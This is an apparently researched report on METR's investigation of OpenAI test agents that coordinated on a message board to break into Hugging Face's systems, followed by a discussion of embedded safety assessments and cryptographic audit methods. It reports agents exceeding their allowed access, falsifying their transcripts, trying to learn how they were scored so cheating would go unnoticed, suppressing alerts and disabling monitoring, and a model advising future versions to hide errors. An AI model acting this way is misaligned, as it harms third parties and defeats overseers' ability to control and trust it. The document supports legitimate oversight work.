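OpenAI gave the outside team a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside software they all used, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning text. The message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too.

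OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed terms excluded similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI made no unmarked redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. It also says it worried somewhat, while drafting and editing the report, about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, but that it stands by its findings.

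### How much of the record was missing

On the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these left out, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

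OpenAI then used a simple search, which METR could inspect, to collect the transcripts of ExploitGym agents that had used the main board between 7 and 13 July. METR drew another 100 messages at random, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and attributed six more to agents in the new set. Since only one message was unattributed, agents outside the set wrote less than about 5% of the messages, with 95% confidence. This is consistent with METR's estimate that the agents in the set wrote well over 95%. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended early, METR thinks it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

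This was a good check because two separate systems had recorded the same events. If someone had removed an embarrassing transcript, the agent's messages would still have been on the board, with no matching transcript. But OpenAI supplied both sets of records, and an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board might appear in neither. METR found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, though it believes these other places carried a small minority of the relevant traffic.

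### Fixing the timeline

The transcripts showed roughly when each agent had started and stopped, but not when it had taken each action. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, it hid one known time and estimated it from the others. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the known times tended to cluster, so these tests were a poor measure of accuracy over long stretches without one. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates for them were accurate to within a few minutes.

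According to the resulting timeline, an agent set up the main board late on 8 July. Another found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and hundreds of agents joined the attack the next day. Many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The estimates are easily accurate enough to put these events in order. They are less reliable for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first, and METR acknowledges that it may have some of those cases wrong.

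### Using AI models to read the logs

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them all for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn a human. For each stretch of a transcript, the model listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, followed some of them back into the transcripts, and wrote a summary. The investigators then read selected passages and a few random ones themselves.

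The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR checked what it could, but short passages were often hard to understand without their context, and METR had to defer to the model a good deal. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified some of the results recorded in their own transcripts. A later search found this in at least 96 transcripts but still missed several cases. The results also depended on how a search was worded. METR's final search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

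GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change it proposed to Hugging Face's code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. A more basic problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them.

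Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor process its confidential logs. Running a model with public weights on OpenAI's own computers might have avoided both problems, if the model was good enough. METR could also have measured the transcript readers' error rate by planting known cases among the transcripts, as a monitor can do with human readers. It gives examples of errors instead, which aren't enough to judge how far to trust the counts.

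METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. So it is less sure of its account of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

### Why the agents attacked

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the test would be scored. The best evidence is that they kept searching after they could produce the answers themselves. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the codes that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success. But they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them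 for cheating. Details of the scorer might have helped them avoid this, while stolen answers would not have.

METR also had AI readers classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The readers found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. These groups overlap too much for the counts to separate the two explanations. When the readers had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these classifications closely, and it says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer. This caution is appropriate because an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of its motives.

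The agents might also have thought the attack was allowed. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, AI readers found many agents acknowledging that the attack was outside their task, and none deciding that it was a legitimate part of the task. Some agents may have been following instructions from others, since 25 of the 100 mentioned an assignment or a division of work. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR's terms did not allow it to investigate whether that training explained their behaviour.

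The confidence METR expresses varies considerably from one finding to another.

| Finding | How sure METR is |
|---|---|
| Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Estimates, the second based on AI classification |
| About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Cannot rule out a small contribution from other models |
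| Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts | All the cases it found were small and obvious; subtler ones may have escaped it |
| Agents did not manage to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts | Found no success up to 13 July, but cannot rule it out |
| Agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans | Found only weak signs, but a few stronger cases could exist |
| No agent tried to warn a human | AI readers found three to six that considered it |

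METR could not determine why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, or whether they would otherwise have achieved their aim. It also could not be certain that the message board was intact, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed much. In its October 2026 post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. Tamper-evident logs, described in a later section, would make any such changes easier to detect.

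### What Hugging Face's records confirmed

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day as METR. The two reports agree on the main events, but their agreement adds little confidence, because METR worked from OpenAI's logs and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had not been asked to confirm it. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the same joint report on Redwood's website, so it doesn't count as a third source. OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The two accounts differ in places. For example, METR says that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI puts the number of credentials found that day at 14.

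Hugging Face's own records are better corroboration. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before anyone connected it with OpenAI. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as how OpenAI learned it was responsible.

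The two companies collected these details separately, before either knew they were investigating the same event, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Their records also agree on the end of the attack. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, when the transcripts show agents losing access. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face said outside forensic specialists had supported its work.

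A victim's records can confirm what an attacker did on the victim's computers, but in this case they could not show how many agents took part, which ones coordinated the others, or what they were trying to achieve. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent had been mapping out what it could do rather than trying to break things. That was a reasonable inference from its actions, but only OpenAI had the agent's reasoning text.

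Hugging Face couldn't confirm what had happened inside OpenAI either. OpenAI reports that one of its security tools raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. This is directly relevant to California's allegation that the company ignored or missed warning signs. OpenAI had little reason to invent such an unflattering detail, so it is probably true. But METR's terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so readers can't learn from METR's report whether there were other alerts.

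### Why the absence of incidents is harder to verify

METR could narrow its search for evidence of the attack on Hugging Face because it knew the victim, the dates and a message board to look for. A monitor checking a claim that no agent has ever attacked anyone would have none of this information.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on 7 July. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all chosen for their connection to the message board or the attack. That selection was sensible for explaining a known event, but the sample provides almost no evidence about whether the other agents misbehaved in unrelated ways. The terms of METR's review also excluded the question of whether agents had used the same board to attack targets other than Hugging Face.

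A monitor looking for unknown incidents may also lack a second record, like the message board, that would reveal gaps in the first. Victims may not come forward either, because they might not notice a quieter intrusion, and some incidents never leave the developer's own systems. OpenAI's account is the main source on the agents' break-in to its infrastructure on 19 July.

### The access an investigation needs

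On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wanted an independent investigation to answer. They include which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. METR also wanted to know whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

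The August investigation was narrow. Six of its seven questions closely resembled questions in the July post. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, or how training had produced the behaviour.

Answering any of these omitted questions would require access that METR did not have. To learn whether the agents would have gone further, investigators would need to run the same model in altered situations. OpenAI had good reason to lock that model away, but it kept the weights in restricted storage, so such tests may still be possible under tight security. To find the cause in training, investigators would need the training tasks, the behaviour they rewarded and copies of the model from different stages. To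 look for a wider pattern, they would need logs from other tests and from ordinary internal use, and they would have to choose the logs themselves.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to American transport accidents, required by law if companies refuse. METR praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data on request, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. The extra data transformed the investigation, but METR received most of it only because OpenAI twice invited the team back. If OpenAI had stopped after the two days originally planned, METR would have had to explain the attack from records of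 less than a third of the agents' activity.

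## Small outside teams working inside a developer

Since METR's visits to OpenAI, some developers have agreed to make on-site access routine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

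### What presence adds to documents

When a developer sends documents to a monitor, it chooses which ones the monitor sees. A monitor working inside the company can look at records where staff keep them, alongside earlier versions and other files in the same folder. Suppose a policy requires staff to review every alert from a monitoring system within a day. A monitor who sees only the policy has no reason to doubt that staff follow it, but one who can open the alert queue can see how long each alert has been waiting. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues expect embedded evaluators to be better at noticing omissions.

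Some safeguards are also hard to test from outside. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and the originals change all the time. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues note that METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A reviewer working from documents would probably have missed it.

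Working on site also lets a monitor follow leads faster. A monitor who sends written questions and gets answers once a week needs about ten weeks for ten rounds. In the developer's office, the same ten rounds might take a few days, so the monitor has time to pursue leads that may come to nothing.

Employees may also say things in person that they wouldn't write in a formal reply, including concerns they haven't raised with management. The engineer who runs a monitoring system usually has some idea of how it fails, even if nobody has written it down. This knowledge helps an outside monitor with little time decide where to look first.

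A developer may be willing to show evaluators more on its premises than over the internet, where a thief could steal their login details. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In some American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on that side's secured computers and take no copies away. An AI developer could use similar rules to let evaluators examine a model's weights without the weights leaving the building.

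None of this shows that monitors have seen everything. A monitor working in the developer's offices with a company laptop still sees only the systems its account can open, and being on site doesn't make an undeclared data centre any easier to detect.

### Three arrangements and their terms

METR and Redwood Research tried out an embedded assessment at OpenAI in July and August 2026. It examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and overlapped in time with METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The broadcaster CNA reports that the two researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the assessment.

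On 15 October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement with METR that gives six METR researchers employee-level access to its models and the right to publish (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*; UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). UA.News, relaying reporting by TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside assessment. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

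OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse models during training. METR will assess monitoring and examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. The terms that follow come partly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

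| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026; Anthropic's chief executive had promised an ongoing arrangement | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December 2026 |
| People | One researcher from each organisation | Six METR employees | Apollo: six people |
| Systems | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, on company laptops | Depends on the task; may include model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
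| Staff contact | Some technical staff; both researchers had an escort on site | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61-page report | METR publishes without prior approval | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: one report, on released models only. Goodfire: findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
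| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the removals | Narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture; METR may explain removals and say whether it finds them justified | Apollo and Transluce: OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, and both may explain how this affects their conclusions |
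| Reported by | CNA | CNA, UA.News | Apollo Research, Transluce, Mowshowitz |

Evaluators have quickly gained some freedom to publish. In November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Those contracts required the company's written approval before any publication and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The new agreements drop much of this control, but Transluce's keeps some of it. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it may not publish any results about such models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public will see only results about released models, which other researchers can test themselves.

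METR's exercise on automated research at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, shows how redaction can weaken an important finding. Boise State Public Radio reports that a recent account of Anthropic using AI to significantly speed up model development has worried people in the field, who ask how close leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. Anthropic redacted so much that others will find METR's work harder to check. A right to publish without approval would not have solved this, because readers still would not have seen the evidence Anthropic was entitled to remove. METR's new right to comment on removals helps more, because readers can at least learn whether METR thinks the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

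### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's plan for OpenAI is specific enough to show what a small team can establish about each claim. Apollo will look for subversion of the methods OpenAI uses to align or control a model or its successors. Besides the access in the table, Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning records that include rewards and any available reasoning text, and the ability to query copies of models from different stages of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

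Apollo can read code to partly test the claim that training did not reward subversion. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at each task, so training rewards subversion if attempts that get around a safeguard or hide a mistake score better than honest ones. Apollo can look for tasks where only some attempts cheated and compare the scores of the cheating and honest attempts. It can also give the same test to copies of the model saved early and late in training to see whether subversion became more common.

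Outside teams have good reason to examine how models behave during training. According to UA.News, OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. A model that has learned to please a grader may also learn to deceive one, though Apollo's finding doesn't prove that training taught the models to subvert anything.

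Six people can't read a whole training run, so Apollo will have to sample. If 20 of 100,000 training tasks reward subversion, a random sample of 1,000 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. An automated search of every task would do better, although Anthropic's scan of its own training environments failed on 4% of them. Apollo also has to trust that OpenAI has handed over all the relevant material. If a model picked up a habit at an earlier stage, outside the agreed period, Apollo won't find where it came from, even with a perfect review of the later stage.

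To check the claim that strong tests do not elicit subversion, Apollo can read OpenAI's existing results and run its own tests on selected released and unreleased models, using tools and computing power from OpenAI. It can build these tests from the company's real tasks, which should make them harder for a model to recognise as tests. The tests cover a sample of situations, so if 3,000 attempts produce no subversion, Apollo can be 95% confident that the rate in situations like those tested is below about one in 1,000. A million similar sessions could still include close to 1,000 cases of subversion.

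Apollo must also trust that the copy it tests is the one OpenAI's staff use, unless it can compare the two. OpenAI may not know whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test, so its assurances can't settle that question. Apollo should say what would count as a strong test before it starts, or anyone who dislikes a clean result can call the tests weak afterwards.

The claim that no model has attempted subversion in internal use is harder to support. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will first see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, which covers only part of that use. Apollo can read the flagged sessions to learn how serious the known cases were, but to find unknown cases it also needs a random sample of unflagged sessions. Even that sample is unlikely to include a rare event. If agents made ten attempts in a million sessions and the monitoring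 missed them all, a random sample of 3,000 sessions would have about a 3% chance of including one.

Apollo must then trust that the logs cover all internal use and that no agent has altered them. Both assumptions are doubtful for earlier periods. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the monitoring system as it stood in July, and OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did either to escape oversight, the claim is already false for that model. Apollo's result will depend heavily on which models and dates the claim covers, so its report should state them next to the conclusion.

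Apollo can test the last claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, by instructing or training a model to subvert a safeguard and counting how often OpenAI's systems flag its reasoning. If the systems flagged 57 of 60 staged cases, the measured rate would be 95%, and the true rate for cases of that kind would probably lie between 86% and 99%. This estimate would apply only to the kinds of cases the team thought of. It would not cover a model that had learned to leave its plans out of its written reasoning, and Apollo might have no example of such a model to test.

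Access to training records helps with this problem. In its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR had to ask the company whether training had penalised the model for writing about deception, and Anthropic's first answer was wrong. If Apollo receives the relevant reward code, it can check for itself whether the grader read the reasoning text and what the grader rewarded. Apollo would still have to trust that no earlier training had applied the same pressure.

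Each result also affects how Apollo should interpret the others. If it finds that subversive reasoning would often escape detection, a lack of flagged cases in internal use is very weak evidence that the model didn't reason this way. If it finds that training rewarded subversion, it should put less trust in a clean test result, because a model that has learned to hide bad behaviour would probably do well on the test.

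### Facts that employees mention in conversation

Under Apollo's terms, a finding that comes from talking to employees needs either independent proof or an attestation from OpenAI. Suppose an engineer mentions that part of the monitoring was off for two weeks in the spring. If Apollo can open the system's records for those weeks, it can look for the gap and report what it finds, using the records as evidence instead of the conversation.

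If Apollo can't access those records, it has to ask OpenAI. OpenAI can attest that the monitoring was off, and Apollo can then publish that fact on OpenAI's authority. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal but not the engineer's account. OpenAI could also attest to something false, but a log or a former employee might later contradict its formal statement.

The rule requiring either records or a formal statement is sensible. Engineers can misremember, and some repeat what they have heard from colleagues, so a report full of unchecked remarks would be unfair to the company and unreliable for readers. Records and formal statements also give readers stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation.

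It works less well for opinions. An engineer might say that the team is too small to read the alerts properly, or that nobody trusts a particular test. Such judgements are often the most useful thing a monitor hears, but no single record proves them, and a company is unlikely to attest to them. Apollo can look for evidence of the same problem, such as a growing number of unread alerts, but a four-month project may be too short for this.

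Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If only two people know about the two-week gap and Apollo has just interviewed one of them, OpenAI can guess who talked. A monitor can reduce this risk by asking for several attestations at once, including some about facts it learned from documents.

If OpenAI declines to attest to a fact, readers will have to judge how likely the fact is to be damaging. Suppose one in ten of the facts Apollo asks about is damaging, and OpenAI declines half of the requests about damaging facts and a tenth of the others to protect trade secrets. Out of 100 requests, it would decline 5 about damaging facts and 9 about harmless ones. A refusal would then raise the chance that the fact is damaging from 10% to about 36%, which is a reason for concern but far from proof. Apollo could make refusals more informative by reporting how many attestations it requested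 and how many OpenAI declined.

### Approved contacts, internal messages and six people

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. The November arrangements fall short of that promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to offer it, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed have said they worry that the company is retreating from the promise. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replies that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review.

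Much of the criticism concerns assessors' conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx told NPR, in a report republished by Boise State Public Radio, that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This helps Apollo reach people it already knows about but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

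The list's usefulness depends on who draws it up. Suppose 10 of 200 relevant employees know about a problem and OpenAI approves 20 people. If it picked them at random, there would be a 66% chance that at least one knew. If it picked managers who had heard only the official account, the chance could be close to zero, even if nobody meant to hide anything. UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest candidates, so Apollo could draw some names at random from a staff list, if it can get one, and report how many OpenAI turned down.

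Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Chat messages are hard to replace as evidence because staff write them while events are happening, usually without expecting an outsider to read them. If an employee wrote in June that an alert looked serious, that message would be better evidence of what the company knew in June than an interview in December. The messages would also help Apollo choose whom to interview, because it could see who had worked on a problem.

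Developers have reason to hesitate over sharing company chat, which contains a lot that is unrelated to safety. CNA notes that companies also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, company devices and a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. OpenAI's terms already include cooling-off periods. Limited access therefore seems feasible. For example, evaluators could search the channels where staff discuss alerts and incidents, after the developer's lawyers remove privileged messages.

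OpenAI's more general reply is that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is fair for a first phase, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce will also publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined, which will give outsiders some evidence of whether access is growing.

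Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, even with an employee's access. He says that access brings an employee's volume of documents, and a team that also designs its own tests will spend most of its time trying to keep up. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Krell replies that a large bank gets whole teams of examiners, who rotate and can rely on decades of established practice.

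The arithmetic supports him if the aim is to read everything. Six people working 40 hours a week for four months have about 4,100 hours between them. At twenty minutes a record, they could read about 12,000 records if they did nothing else. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test runs that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the team couldn't read even one log per agent from those runs. AI models can read far more, but METR found in August that they overlook things and that people then have to check their work.

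A small team can disprove a claim that a safeguard has no weaknesses by finding one, even if the team leaves much else unread. One METR employee found weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks, and two researchers found weaknesses at OpenAI in about the same time. Having few people matters far more when a developer wants support for a claim that something never happened.

Krell describes the areas that auditors don't reach as "sampling error dressed up as assurance". The problem may be worse, because a monitor can calculate the error of a random sample. If a team chooses by judgement which systems to examine, its results give no measure of what it would have found in the others. The team should therefore publish a list of what it did not examine. Apollo's two reports will include the questions Apollo could not assess.

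Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They recommend involving several organisations when one lacks the necessary expertise, and want developers to give a reason whenever they refuse a request. The supply of qualified evaluators may limit how quickly such assessments can be set up. METR already has six people at Anthropic and plans two assessments at OpenAI, and employees it sends to one company cannot test models elsewhere at the same time.

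### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

No outside team has worked inside an AI developer long enough to show what years of access can achieve. Britain has a longer record of this kind of access with telecommunications equipment. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The centre employed a few dozen specialists with government security clearance, who could read the source code of the products Huawei sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff. From 2014 an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior British cyber security official, supervised the work and published an annual report.

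The Board concluded in its first three annual reports that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In July 2018 it wrote that it could give only limited assurance of this, and it repeated that conclusion in 2019 and 2020. In 2019 it also reported no material progress on the problems it had raised.

Part of the difficulty was that the centre could not confirm that British networks were running the code it had read. A build process turns source code into the file that runs on the equipment. To show that the two correspond, a reviewer builds the source independently and checks that the result is identical to the file the company ships. Huawei's build process was too inconsistent for this, and the company kept poor track of which components went into each version. The Board's 2019 report concluded that the products had no end-to-end integrity.

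The centre was good at finding faults, and in 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. The government's National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe that the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state, and the Board attributed them to poor engineering. Reviews of AI developers' risk reports followed the same pattern. Reviewers with good access found many honest mistakes but did not settle whether the company could deliberately hide something.

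By 2018 the centre's staff had probably done more than a hundred person-years of work on products whose source code they could read in full. Apollo's six people will do two person-years of work at OpenAI, with access to selected material. Apollo's task is narrower, but its reports are unlikely to give more than limited assurance about OpenAI as a whole.

An embedded team at an AI developer has the same matching problem. After reading the code of a monitoring system, the settings of a training run or the results of a test, it has to show that the company uses the version the team reviewed. Unlike the Huawei centre, the team can send trial cases through the live monitoring system and see whether it flags them, which makes the task easier. But the task is also harder in one way, because reading the code that trained a model doesn't tell anyone how the model will behave. Staff may also replace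 a model or change a monitoring system within weeks, as OpenAI did during the METR and Redwood pilot.

The team could ask the developer to record a cryptographic commitment for each version the team reviews, then check the running version against it on days the team chooses. The team should try this in the first weeks. The specialists in Banbury had been reading Huawei's code for more than seven years before the Board withdrew its earlier assurance.

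## Proofs about computations that keep the data secret

A cryptographic commitment can show an embedded team that a file has changed. It is also the starting point for checks in which the monitor never sees the developer's model, data or logs.

To make a commitment, the developer uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. Suppose a record consists of a single character, 1 if an AI agent's monitoring was on and 0 if it was off. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns "1" into a 64-character code that begins 6b86b273, and "0" into one that begins 5feceb66. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, so a developer that has published the code for "1" can't later present the record as a 0.

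Hashing alone wouldn't keep such a short record secret, because anyone could hash both possible characters and see which result matches the code. The developer therefore adds a long random number to the record before hashing it. It publishes the code, called the commitment, and keeps the record and the random number secret. It later gives both to the monitor, which hashes them again and checks that the result matches the commitment.

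One code can also cover a million records. To build a structure called a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash remains. To open one record, the developer gives the monitor that record and about 20 hashes (640 bytes in all), and the monitor uses them to recalculate the final code. The other records stay secret. A monitor can therefore make the developer lock a full list, then draw a sample from it without ever holding the list.

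### Tamper-evident logs

In a tamper-evident log, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. An attacker who controls the computer could recalculate all the hashes, so the developer has to regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.

This would have helped METR check the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it before OpenAI made its copy. If OpenAI had sent an outside party a hash of the board every hour, METR could have confirmed that nobody had altered the messages posted before the agents gained those rights, except perhaps those from the hour just before.

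The hashes would not have exposed a message that was false when an agent wrote it. They would also have preserved the results that agents falsified in their own transcripts. A dishonest developer could also keep two logs and show a different one to each monitor. Publishing the hashes where every monitor sees the same list makes this deception harder.

### Recomputing parts of a training run

Commitments also let a monitor check how a developer trained a model. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and anyone with the weights, data and settings at one point can repeat the next few steps. The basic protocol works like this:

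1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, along with the data, settings and random numbers that it used in between.
2. It immediately sends the monitor a commitment to each checkpoint and its records.
3. After the run, the monitor picks some of the 100-step segments at random.
4. The developer loads the files for those segments onto computers that both sides trust. The computers check the files against the commitments, start from the earlier checkpoint and repeat the steps.
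5. The computers compare their result with the developer's next checkpoint and tell the monitor only whether the two match.

A run of 100,000 steps has 1,000 segments. Recomputing 30 of them takes about 3% of the computing power of the original run and has a 96% chance of including a false segment if 100 are false, but only a 3% chance if one is false. The developer also has to store 1,000 checkpoints. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters fill about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the checkpoints would take 800 terabytes, plus the extra numbers that the training software needs to resume. The monitor receives only 32 kilobytes of hashes.

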